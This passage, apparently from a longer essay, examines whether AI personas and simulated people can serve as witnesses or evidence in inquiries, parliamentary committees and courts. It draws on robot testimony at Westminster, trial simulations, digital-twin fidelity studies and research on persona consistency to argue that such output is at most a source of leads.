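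An anonymous caller may have been at the flood, while the persona's lead is closer to a guess based on accounts of many other floods. That guess has some use because the same failures recur across disasters, such as failed warnings, blocked drains and unopened emails. The model's tendency to produce the usual story makes it a poor witness but a decent source of things to check. It will be worse at suggesting whatever was peculiar to this town.

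Counsel could get much the same checklist by asking a chatbot what commonly goes wrong in floods, without inventing a resident. But a persona may help her notice things from an unfamiliar position. If she questions a persona of a deaf resident, she may realise that nobody has asked how deaf people were supposed to get the warning, and she should then find some deaf residents to ask.

### Machines before committees

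Two committees at Westminster have questioned robots. On 16 October 2018 the House of Commons Education Committee heard from Pepper, a humanoid robot from Middlesex University, during an inquiry into automation and skills. The transcript lists Pepper first among five witnesses. The chair, Robert Halfon, said he had wanted to showcase the university's work. When he introduced the robot, he did not say what status its answers had or who was responsible for them.

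Pepper gave five short answers that read like a university prospectus, and the MPs then questioned the human witnesses. A former teacher on the committee asked how Pepper would fit into a classroom. Professor Martin Loomes replied that Pepper would fall over on steps or carpet and that the network almost certainly wouldn't work. Pepper's answer about classrooms had mentioned neither problem.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more careful when it questioned Ai-Da, a robot artist that uses a language model to speak, and Aidan Meller, who directs the project, on 11 October 2022. According to the transcript of *A creative future* (2022), the chair, Baroness Stowell, told Meller that the robot was providing evidence but was "not a witness in its own right", and that he was "ultimately responsible for the statements it makes". A footnote calls Ai-Da a proxy witness for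 Meller.

This is a sensible ruling, and it gives the robot's statements whatever weight Meller's own would have had, but it was awkward to apply. Meller had asked for questions in advance, saying that the language model gave better answers with more time. When a peer asked if he was the puppet master, he said he would love to say yes, but he was not. Lord Foster then noticed that Ai-Da had talked about artists using technology, while Meller seemed to expect the machine to have creative breakthroughs of its own, and asked whether the two disagreed. If a proxy contradicts the person it speaks for, the committee cannot tell which statement is that person's evidence. Meller resolved the matter by giving his own opinion, which he could have done without the robot. Hern (2022), in *Ai-Da the robot sums up the flawed logic of Lords debate*, reported experts' view that the people to hear from were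 roboticists and those whose work AI already affects.

Both sessions had one good reason to include a machine, which is that they were partly about machines. If a committee wants to know how fluently a robot can talk, hearing it talk is direct evidence, whether or not what it says is true. A South Korean lawmaker, Lee Jeong-heon, relied on only this kind of evidence in October 2026. He brought two Chinese humanoid robots to the opening of the parliamentary audit to show how far China had got, according to Novinky.cz's *Čínští roboti pochodovali parlamentem Jižní Koreje. Šlo o varování* (2026).

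Using testimony only to raise questions is harder when members ask about subjects other than the model itself. Government Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Testifies at Pennsylvania House Hearing* describes a February 2024 policy hearing to which Republican members of the Pennsylvania House invited ChatGPT. They asked it how to bring manufacturing jobs to the state. They also asked what share of American jobs AI would affect within five years, and it gave estimates of 20 to 40 percent. A legislator could treat that range as a lead and look for the studies behind it, but could not responsibly put it in a report.

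The committee's chairman, Joshua Kail, saw the problem. He asked the human experts whether a ChatGPT built in Galileo's time would have said that the Earth was flat. An IBM vice president answered that it might, if its training data suggested so. (Educated people in Galileo's time knew that the Earth was round, so a model trained on their books would more likely have said that it stood still.)

Legislators now mostly use chatbots before hearings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that members of Congress and their staff use them to prepare questions for witnesses, among other things. Senator Bernie Sanders interviewed Claude on camera, but in his own office and outside any committee, according to VTDigger's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (2026). The media lawyer Stuart Brotman took that video as a reason to bring AI into hearing rooms, "Not as a witness" but to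 help the questioner. In a column reprinted by QOSHE as *AI could finally make congressional hearings work better*, he suggests having a model compare a witness's past statements, find contradictions and plan follow-up questions for likely evasions. This fits the leads-only view well, because anyone can check a contradiction by reading the two transcripts.

### Rehearsals

Rehearsal is perhaps the easiest use to defend, because it produces no findings and nobody would put the practice session in evidence. Counsel could practise on the persona before interviewing bereaved parents, which might spare the parents some clumsy questions.

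*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, in which language models play the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer through the five stages of a Chinese criminal trial. The system starts from the defendant's details, the indictment and the evidence. Each main agent has a job description, a memory of the trial so far and a strategy that it revises after every stage. The agents can look up statutes and search past cases. At the end, the simulated judge passes sentence.

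The researchers ran SimCourt on 200 real cases and compared the sentences it gave with the actual ones. They also ran it without the simulated trial to see what the trial contributed.

| Measure | With the simulated trial | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prison term in the correct statutory range | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Average error in the prison term | 35% | 41% |
| Correct on whether the court gave probation | 73.0% | 50.5% |
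| Correct on whether the court imposed a fine | 83.5% | 68.0% |

The simulated trial made almost no difference to the system's accuracy on the statutory range, where one percentage point represents two cases. It helped much more with probation, which the system had otherwise predicted about as well as chance. An average error of 35% means missing a 20-month sentence by about seven months, so no court should use the system to sentence anyone. A defence lawyer could still use a simulation to learn which of her arguments the prosecutor is likely to attack.

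Legal experts also compared the simulated speeches with video of 20 real trials, and in many respects rated the simulated judges and lawyers higher. This is encouraging for teaching, but it has little bearing on whether a simulated trial finds the truth. The simulated defendant is based only on the case file, so even skilful questioning cannot bring out a fact that the police missed.

Lawyers have long tested their cases on mock juries of paid volunteers. Simulated jurors would be a cheap substitute, and researchers have also simulated Supreme Court justices as practice for oral argument. A lawyer who uses simulated jurors to find out which exhibit is confusing can check the result by showing the exhibit to a colleague. But if she advises her client to refuse a settlement because 70% of the simulated jurors found for him, she is using them to predict the verdict, and she needs to know whether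 they vote as real jurors do.

### Future residents and hens

A witness or other evidence can usually confirm a lead. But citizens' assemblies (randomly chosen members of the public who deliberate on a policy) sometimes have to consider people who will live in the neighbourhood in 2070, or animals such as hens, and nobody can call either as a witness.

People already speak for future generations. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan as themselves and others to plan as if they were living in 2060. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, an economist who helped develop the method, has reported that the groups imagining 2060 were more willing to tackle difficult problems that take a long time to solve.

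Unlike a commissioner, a persona can answer questions from every table in the assembly at once, for as long as people like. The organisers can also write one resident of 2070 for each of three flood projections, which makes the differences easier to grasp. But all of the information still comes from the projections, and a human advocate with the same briefing could convey most of it. In Yahaba, the residents had to imagine 2060 for themselves, which may be why the exercise worked, and an assembly that only listens to a persona misses that step.

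The organisers' choice of persona can also prejudge the decision. A woman who was born in the rebuilt quarter and loves it will exist only if the town rebuilds. If the town moves uphill, other people will be born there and may be just as fond of their home. An assembly that hears from only one of these personas hears only one side of the argument, and no survey can show that either persona is inaccurate, because the people they represent have not been born.

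Researchers can observe what animals do, and have measured, for example, how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest box. Hearing "I need somewhere to lay" from a hen persona may lead an assembly member to ask about nests, and an animal behaviour researcher can then describe the experiment. The persona adds nothing to the experiment's result, and might give members the false impression that hens have opinions on policy matters such as farm subsidies.

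### Claims that anyone can check

In a few cases a model's output can settle a question, because listeners can check it without relying on the credibility of its source. If a persona states that 8,051 is 83 × 97, they can do the multiplication themselves.

A machine-checked proof extends this to claims that no listener could verify by hand. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the checker is sound, a false statement will not pass, so P(passes | claim false) is close to zero and the likelihood ratio is very large, no matter who wrote the proof.

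Anthropic (2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. This kind of work used to take people years, and the proof for one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Nobody has to trust Claude's account of the libraries, because anyone can run the proof checker.

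The inquiry still has to read exactly what the proof establishes. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proof establishes that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That guarantee is valuable, but narrower than "the library is safe". An engineer might prove that the siren's control program always sends the alarm signal when the upstream gauge passes 3.5 metres. The inquiry could accept this completely and still not know whether the siren sounded, because the battery may have been flat.

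Most of what a persona says cannot be put in this form, but parts can come close. A statement like "Page 14 of the council's log shows a failed test in March" is easy to check, unlike "I remember the silence."

### How a lead becomes a finding

The main objection to the leads-only view is that a vivid lead can turn into a finding without anyone deciding that it should. This happened with a human source, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. His account passed through German and American military intelligence, and in February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the laboratories to the UN Security Council as fact. According to the presidential commission that reported in 2005, the CIA could not question the engineer until March 2004, and then concluded that he had made up his account. Some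 officers had doubted him before the war, but most analysts already treated the laboratories as established.

In the flood inquiry, the persona's suggestion could become an assumed fact in a few small steps. Counsel notes that the persona "suggests the siren failed". Her assistant enters "siren failure?" in the list of issues. The next draft omits the question mark, and a barrister asks a resident when she first realised that the siren had failed. The resident, who slept through most of the night, may then fit her memory to the question.

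The last step does the most damage because it corrupts the evidence meant to test the lead. Samantha Chan and colleagues at MIT studied a version of this step in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024). They showed 200 people a video of a crime and then interviewed some of them, with misleading questions mixed in. People interviewed by a chatbot that reinforced their wrong answers formed more than three times as many false memories as people who had no interview. An investigator who favours a lead may reinforce witnesses' wrong answers in a similar way.

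Stating clearly that a persona is not a witness does not always stop people from treating its output as testimony. Minutes after Baroness Stowell had explained that Ai-Da was not a witness, another peer remarked that the machine was in a sense self-aware, since it had described its own deficiencies. Meller later told the committee that Ai-Da "does not understand, full stop". Output meant for private use can also end up on the record. The Inquirer reports that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill.

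As a safeguard, counsel can remove the persona's voice by rewriting every lead as a neutral question before anyone else sees it, so that "I heard no siren" becomes "Did the siren sound, and who would know?" She should avoid "Why did the siren fail?", which assumes the answer. She can also record each lead, what she did about it and what she found. Finally, she can delete the persona's words from the draft report to check whether every finding still stands.

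The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson recommends saying where knowledge comes from so that others can check it. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), she warns that a chatbot's answer may not have come from the source it names, but notes that people can still read that source. That is enough if the answer is used only as a lead. She adds that somebody has to set aside resources for the checking. A body with 500 leads and one investigator will struggle to do this.

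Striking out the persona's words exposes a finding that openly relies on them, but not their influence on a chairman who heard the persona in the first week and has read every document since with its claim about a silent siren in mind. Experimenters have studied how far listeners can discount such statements, though an inquiry need not rely on that ability if it keeps the persona away from the chairman. Counsel's team would see the leads, and the chairman would see only the evidence they led to. Committees can't separate these roles as fully, because the same members ask the questions and agree the report, but their staff could sift the leads.

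Even with all of these precautions, the agenda can be one-sided. The charity's persona may raise forty good questions about the council and none about the water company upstream. If the inquiry follows up all forty, the report will blame the wrong body even though every finding rests on sound evidence. The council can reply with its own questions, but residents without a sponsor can't easily do that. The chairman should therefore keep part of his time for questions that these residents send in themselves.

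## Do simulated people answer as real people do?

A persona's answers can suggest a good question even if they are inaccurate. But an inquiry that bases any part of a finding on what simulated residents say needs to know their fidelity, meaning how closely their answers match those of the people they represent. Since 2023, researchers have measured fidelity by asking people and models the same questions and comparing the answers.

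How closely simulated people match real ones depends on what the inquiry wants to know. It might ask what the woman who drowned would have thought about rebuilding, what share of all residents oppose returning, or how residents differ from one another, such as whether tenants are keener to go back than owners. A model can do well at one of these and badly at the others, so a single accuracy figure for "simulated people" means little.

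### The first experiments

Lisa Argyle and colleagues opened the field with *Out of One, Many* (2023). According to *S²-MAS* (2026), they gave the model GPT-3 short backstories made of demographic details and compared its answers for each subgroup with survey samples. The answers on voting matched closely enough that they proposed "silicon samples" as a research tool. However, the backstories included party and ideology, which make a person's vote easy to guess.

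Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated individuals rather than groups. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of attitudes), took a personality test and played economic games for money. A model read each person's transcript and answered as that person, without seeing the answers it had to predict. Two weeks later the participants answered everything again, because people do not always give the same answers twice.

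The first version, which used GPT-4o, reported that the replicas were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. In the revised version of November 2026, participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers. A guesser who knows nothing about the individual participants and gives everybody the sample's most common answer is right 59.3% of the time. By the same measure, the guesser is 75% as accurate as the participants themselves.

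### What one named person would say

The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of information about a person.

| Basis for the answer | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
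| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Age, race, party and the like took the model barely beyond the most common answer. Most persona panels give their personas little more than that, so no single member of such a panel is a good guide to any particular person. The interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the remaining gap. (Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that sells simulations of this kind.)

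Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University got much weaker results with a similar design in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a misleading article or accept an algorithm in hiring. They built a replica, or digital twin, of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the replicas scored 0.748. GPT-4.1 scored 0.746 when given only the person's demographics and 0.734 when given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

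The 500 answers helped the replicas reflect how participants ranked relative to each other. If one participant was keener on something than another, that participant's replica was somewhat more likely to be keener too. But the average correlation between people and their replicas was only 0.20, which the researchers liken to the correlation between height and intelligence. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the correlation.

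The difference between the two projects may come partly from the model, but more of it probably comes from how close the questions were to the material. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The economic games had no such link to what people had talked about. In the games, the same model simulated the same people, but replicas built from two-hour interviews and surveys did no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. The replicas missed people's choices by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the average.

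These correlations can be roughly converted into weight. Suppose half the people and half the replicas answer yes to a yes-or-no question. At a correlation of 0.20, a replica gives the same answer as its person 60 times in 100, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. Park and colleagues' best replicas reached 0.76 on yes-or-no survey questions, by a measure that estimates the leaning behind each answer. At that level, a replica matches its person about 77.5% of the time, and the ratio is about 3.4. A family could ask for about that much weight for a replica's opinion on rebuilding, if the drowned woman had left as much relevant material as a long interview and a long questionnaire.

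Courts, committees and inquiries should give a persona's testimony less weight when one answer sounds nobler than another. Peng and colleagues' replicas matched real people's answers less closely on questions where social approval was at stake, and seemed to lean towards the approved answer. Examples of such answers include a dead man forgiving his killer, or a dead woman wishing her neighbours would move somewhere safer.

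### What share of a group holds a view

Errors about individuals can cancel out. A model that mistakes one supporter for an opponent and one opponent for a supporter may still get the total right. This is why sponsors of persona panels tend to defend the totals but not the individual answers.

Averaging the replicas' answers does not fully cancel their individual errors. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the replicas' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that would be about 18 percentage points. The researchers compare this to the error expected from asking ten people chosen at random, though the calculation gives about eight people.

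The same conversion works for the newer results. On Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues' 1,052 demographic personas missed the average by 0.31 standard deviations, which makes them as informative as about ten real people. The richest replicas missed by 0.16, equivalent to about 39 people. To build those replicas, an inquiry would first have to interview a thousand residents for two hours each, and it could ask them about rebuilding in the same interviews.

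Polling organisations have reached similar conclusions. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that digital twins estimated the American public mood poorly in tests at the Pew Research Center, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The firm Verasight put questions from pollsters and market researchers to 2,000 American adults, then had a model answer the same questions using those people's demographics. Verasight reports in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* that the simulated samples failed on both political and non-political questions. Pollsters have an interest in this conclusion, as simulation companies do in the opposite one, but the academic results agree with the pollsters'.

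A sponsor also cannot use one model's record to support testimony from another. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the models differed substantially and were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

### How people within a group differ

Suppose that half the residents of the low quarter are tenants and half are owners, and that 60% of tenants and 40% of owners want to return. A panel reports 90% and 10%. Both versions give a total of 50%, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Yet the chairman would conclude that the disagreement is mainly between tenants and owners, when most of it is within each group.

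Simulated people tend to vary less than real people and to fit their group or ideology too closely. In Smith's companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Peng and colleagues' replicas varied less than the people they represented on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of answers from demographic personas was 70% of the human spread, and rich material raised it to 87%. The demographic personas' attitudes also matched their ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. For example, a simulated conservative seldom wants stricter pollution rules, though a real one may.

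*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that both problems follow from how developers train models. Training text rarely identifies its author, so a model learns what outsiders say about a group along with what its members say about themselves. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours a group's typical answer over its unusual ones. The researchers tested four models, with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities, and found both problems. A model that plays a blind resident may therefore answer as a sighted person imagines a blind person would, and ten such personas may all give much the same answer.

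This matters more to an inquiry than to a company testing a slogan, because an inquiry often needs to hear from unusual residents, such as the night-shift worker or the one tenant with a boat. These are the people most likely to be missing from a simulated panel.

Models do better at saying which way a group leans. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how particular groups, defined by age or region for example, had answered. The test covered 382 real differences that were too large to be sampling noise. The models got the direction right between 79% and 83% of the time, if one counts an answer that simply repeated the national figure as half right. Imam's own model, which learned from more than 12 million published group results, got 84%. A simple statistical formula based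 on how each group usually departs from the national figure got 77%. (Imam founded the company that sells the system.)

If the errors fall evenly in both directions, being right 80% of the time gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, which is respectable evidence. An inquiry that had a sound survey of the whole town and wanted to know whether older residents were more opposed than the rest could reasonably use such a result to decide what to investigate next, and perhaps give it a little weight. But the models were given the true total, which an inquiry without a survey does not have, and the formula could have supplied most of what they added.

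### Simulated jurors

A lawyer who uses simulated jurors to decide whether her client should speak wants to know how much a statement would change the verdict on average. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested this on 20 models. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, each with two contrasting defendants, and a speech of about 15 sentences for each defendant. A practising lawyer reviewed them. Twelve juror personas, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, then chose a charge or an acquittal with and without the speech. This produced 432,000 decisions, which Wu scored for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

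Wu concludes that the simulated jurors' behavior is consistent with many findings about human jurors. Conservative personas were harsher than liberal ones, most decisions did not change after the speech, and speeches often backfired because jurors took remorse as an admission. This seems fair as a description of general tendencies. But the models were presumably trained on the research on juries, or on text shaped by it, so they may be reproducing what people write about jurors.

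The lawyer needs to know the size and direction of the effect, and on these the models match people only loosely. Twelve American laypeople judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the speech. On average, the speeches made their verdicts 0.29 points harsher. On the same cases, the models' shifts ranged from 0.50 points more lenient (Gemini 3 Flash) to 0.92 points harsher (Qwen3), and 16 of the 20 models moved in the same direction as the people. The lawyer would therefore put her client on the stand if she used Gemini 3 Flash but not if she used Qwen3.

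The choice of cases mattered too. Speeches made Grok 4.3 more lenient by 0.31 points over all 500 cases but harsher by 0.31 points on those 25. Twelve people are also too few to estimate the human figure precisely, so nobody yet knows which models came closest to it. Nearly all of the twelve placed themselves near the political centre, so they couldn't test Wu's most consistent result, that jurors go easier on defendants whose background suits their own politics. The simulated jurors never deliberated, whereas real jurors have to argue until they agree.

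### Questions unlike the ones tested

Most tests reuse questions from earlier research, so the answers may be in the model's training text. Peng and colleagues could check whether this matters because their studies included both famous experiments and new ones. Some tested the default effect, which is people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. The replicas showed the effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new version. They had apparently learned the published result but not the general tendency behind it.

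Models can still be accurate on unfamiliar questions. The two Claude models did better than Imam's specialised model on questions whose wording was new to the specialised model. Matching a group's real results would have meant changing three or four of every 100 answers the Claude models predicted, compared with nearly five for the specialised model. Broad knowledge seems to help on questions that narrow training does not cover. Again, though, the models had been given the national result.

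Imam's study of a planned metro closure shows what can happen without such an anchor. A conventional formula predicted that about 9% of affected riders would change their behaviour. When Imam gave the specialised model that estimate to adjust, it predicted 12%. Without any starting estimate, it predicted 45%, and its answers barely changed with the length of the delay. The closure has not happened yet, so none of these figures has been tested, but riders should respond differently to a two-minute delay than to a forty-minute one.

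The question about returning to the low quarter is more like the metro closure than a national opinion poll. The answers depend on things like who lost a relative and whose insurer has paid, and no earlier survey of the quarter provides a baseline. The inquiry should therefore discount the panel heavily.

### Turning accuracy into weight

Suppose that researchers have run the charity's kind of panel in many flooded towns where good surveys later established what residents wanted. Where a majority really opposed returning, the panel reported majority opposition 80% of the time. Where no such majority existed, it still reported one 50% of the time, because the model tends to assume that flood victims want to leave. If the panel now reports majority opposition in the low quarter,

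LR = 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.6

A chairman who thought opposition as likely as not should move to odds of 1.6 to 1, or about 62%. If he already thought it 75% likely, he should move to about 83%. The panel's answer deserves some weight, but much less than "right in 80% of cases" suggests to someone who hasn't seen the rest of its record.

The same panel would be more informative if it reported no majority, because an answer that goes against a model's usual habit is stronger evidence than one that follows it. The panel reports no majority in 20% of towns where a majority exists and in 50% of towns where none does, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4. A 50% prior probability that a majority exists would fall to about 29%.

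If the panel reported majority opposition equally often in both kinds of town, the ratio would be 1 and the chairman would learn nothing.

The record must contain enough cases. With ten towns of each kind, 80% and 50% mean eight reports and five, and the usual 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. Because that range includes 1, the chairman could not rule out that the panel was worthless. With a hundred towns of each kind, the range narrows to between 1.3 and 2.0. Nobody has surveyed two hundred flooded towns for this purpose, so a sponsor will have to rely on records from other questions, which raises doubts about whether the results carry over to a new one.

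Reducing a panel's result to "majority" or "no majority" also loses information. A panel that reports 90% opposition should shift the chairman's view more than one that reports 51%, if its past figures have risen and fallen with the real ones.

### Why a thousand personas are not a thousand witnesses

When independent witnesses agree, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten independent witnesses with a ratio of 1.6 each would have a combined ratio of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, which would take a chairman from even odds to 99%. A sponsor could not get the same result by running the panel ten times if the model makes the same mistake on every run. The ten reports would always agree, so their combined ratio would still be 1.6.

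Personas built on one model fall somewhere between these extremes. Let each persona's answer miss the truth by some error, let the errors be equally large on average, and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two personas. The average of n such answers is then as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 personas and r = 0.3, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3. It is 2.7 with ten personas and still 3.3 with 100,000, because it can never exceed 1 ÷ r. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective number for 1,000 personas to about 91.

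The 0.3 is only an illustration. To estimate r for a real panel, a researcher would compare its answers with people's answers on many questions and see whether the personas tend to err in the same direction. There is good reason to expect a high value, because the answers of Peng and colleagues' replicas were closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. All the personas start from the model's default answers, and each description shifts them only part of the way towards a particular person's.

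The formula assumes a plain average, with errors that balance out to zero over many questions. It therefore leaves out any bias that all the personas share on every question, such as the constant 8-point overstatement that extra runs could not remove. A panel with such a bias is less accurate than its effective number implies.

Using models from several companies helps only to the extent that they make different errors. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked leading models about 107 disputed issues, with no persona assigned. On 21 of them, every model that took the full test took one side at least 95% of the time, though supplied arguments could easily shift a model's stance on most issues. These models all agreed every time that AI is good for society, but the public is not unanimous on this.

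Human witnesses also share errors. Thirty residents who have all read the same newspaper report count as fewer independent witnesses than thirty who have not, and the formula applies to them too. But counsel can ask a resident, unlike a persona, what she saw before she read the paper. In *Perales*, the Supreme Court trusted the medical reports partly because each doctor had worked independently, and a court cannot have that assurance about any two personas on one model.

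### How many people a model is worth

Calculating the effective number requires knowing r and ruling out a shared bias. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) avoids both problems by working backwards from the model's actual misses.

They begin with a set of questions that real people have answered. For each question they draw k simulated answers and calculate a confidence interval, the range in which the human average ought to lie. With few simulated answers the interval is wide and usually contains the human average. As k grows, the interval shrinks around the model's own average, and where the model is wrong, it soon excludes the human one. In their illustration, the true figure is 40% and the model's is 60%. Six simulated answers give a range too wide to be useful, and by about 18 the range is narrow and wrong. The method finds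 the largest k at which the intervals still contain the human average on nearly all the questions. (The researchers widen every interval by a fixed factor to make this possible, and divide by that factor at the end.)

They interpret the result as the number of real people the model effectively contains. The model is like a call centre with a fixed staff, drawn at random from the population, one of whom answers each call. Someone who rings a million times will learn exactly what the staff think, but no more about the population than they could learn from a survey of that staff.

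On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4o did best of the eight models, and its answers were about as informative as those of 58 real people. When the models predicted how many pupils would answer each of 412 school mathematics questions correctly, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, 58 is of the same order as the 10 and 39 calculated from Park and colleagues' results with Opus 5.5, though those figures come from different questions and a different method.

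For the flood inquiry, 58 respondents would give the charity's 62% a margin of error of about 12 points, so an even split would be just possible. Twenty respondents would give a margin of about 21 points. Either margin is far more realistic than the 3 points a sponsor would get by treating 1,000 personas as 1,000 people. The figure of 58 also gives the chairman a practical comparison, because a charity worker could question that many residents in a few days.

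Unlike the effective number, this method counts every kind of error, including a bias that all the personas share, because it compares the model's answers with real people's answers. Its guarantee assumes that the new question is drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, and it holds on average over that pool, not for each question in it. A guarantee based on a pool of national questions about science, politics and health does not cover whether people in one flooded quarter want to go home. An inquiry that wanted such a number would need a pool of questions about displaced communities, and the gap between 58 and 20 shows how much the pool matters.

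### Why none of this helps with the siren

Every experiment described so far compares simulated answers with what people think, prefer or choose. The testimony from the charity's persona also includes a factual claim that no siren sounded, and even the most favourable results from these experiments are not evidence for that claim.

Opinions in a group follow patterns. Older people tend to differ from younger ones, and owners from tenants, in similar ways from town to town. These patterns appear in the text that models learn from, so a model can apply them to a town it has never read about. But a siren sounding on a particular night is a single event. To know about it, someone must have heard it or learned of it from something it affected, such as a log, a recording or another person who heard it.

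Even a persona that spoke exactly as residents of flooded towns speak would have had no contact with the events in this town. It would say "no siren" equally often whether or not the siren had sounded here, so the likelihood ratio would still be 1.

Models can sometimes infer a particular fact from other facts. Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. The model infers that this person probably has no job, and so no supervisor. The inference is sound because full-time students are less likely to have a boss. If the charity's notes recorded that the siren had failed its last three tests, a model could infer that it had probably failed again, and an inquiry could check that reasoning against the notes.

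Adding more personas does not help either. A sponsor could ask 1,000 simulated residents about the siren and report that 70% heard nothing. That figure would depend on how often sirens fail in the stories the model was trained on, not on whether this siren sounded, even though it would look like the result of a house-to-house inquiry.

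## Can a simulated witness be cross-examined?

A real house-to-house inquiry also produces names, so counsel can call the people counted in its figures and question them. Suppose a resident of the low quarter testifies that no siren sounded. The council's lawyer can test her perception by asking which room she was in, her memory by asking what she told her sister the next morning, her sincerity by asking whether she is suing the council, and her wording by asking what she means by "no siren". The chairman watches her answer and decides how far to trust her.

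These questions work because the resident's answers depend on more than the questions. She was in one room and not another, and her sister can contradict her. A persona will answer the same questions as readily, so the federal rules committee's objection that nobody can cross-examine an AI process is not literally true. But the persona's answers depend only on the model, the material its sponsor supplied and the conversation so far.

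### The same questions put to a persona

If counsel asks the charity's persona where it was that night, it might reply that it was in the back bedroom with the window shut. If the interview notes mention a back bedroom, counsel has learned something about what the notes contain and can call the resident who slept there. If they don't, the model has made up the bedroom because it is a likely detail. Further questions will then produce more invented details, such as a creaking stair or a view of the river, which don't help establish whether anyone could have heard a siren.

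Skilful questioning can make this worse. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe WitnessSim, a simulator they built for junior lawyers to practise depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. They based its personas on 300 transcripts of real testimony in American opioid litigation. Techniques that lawyers use on difficult people also worked on the personas. In 93% of the tests, personas set to be evasive began by dodging and ended with a substantive answer. That suits a practice tool, but the tests measured whether an answer was specific, not whether it was true. A chairman who watched counsel draw a specific answer from an evasive persona could easily think that counsel had uncovered the facts.

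Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, used interrogation techniques to test personas' memory. They started from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, who asked linked follow-up questions, confronted people with outside facts and made them tell their story again. The researchers put 50 questions to each of 80 personas from eight existing systems, and to 63 real people. One persona named its spouse, said the spouse had died in 2004, and then dated the marriage to 2018. A human witness who said this would be lying or badly confused, but the persona probably had no wedding date until somebody asked for one.

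In five of the eight systems, the personas contradicted themselves less often than the people did, perhaps because they disclosed less. People gave a substantive reply 86% of the time, compared with between 20% and 71% for the personas in those five systems. Larger problems appeared when the researchers wiped the conversation and asked the same basic questions, such as age and number of children, in a new session. The share of matching answers ranged from 31% to 92% across the systems. Within a single conversation, a model can read its own earlier answers, so consistency there is weak evidence that a persona would give the same answers in a new one.

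A simulated witness can tell the same story throughout questioning and still get the facts wrong. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 25-turn interviews with simulated psychiatric patients, based on 30 patient profiles. Two models marked the results from 1 to 5. Four earlier designs scored between 4.4 and 5.0 for consistency, but only between 1.0 and 2.7 for keeping to the clinical facts in the profile. One patient said a friend had stayed on the phone until she got home, which her profile doesn't mention. The paper's own design keeps the facts in a file that the conversation cannot alter, and checks replies against it. This raised the score for keeping to the facts, with one model giving it 3.7 and the other 2.3. The charity could tie its persona to the interview notes in the same way and the persona would invent less, but judging by these scores, it would still invent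 too much for a witness.

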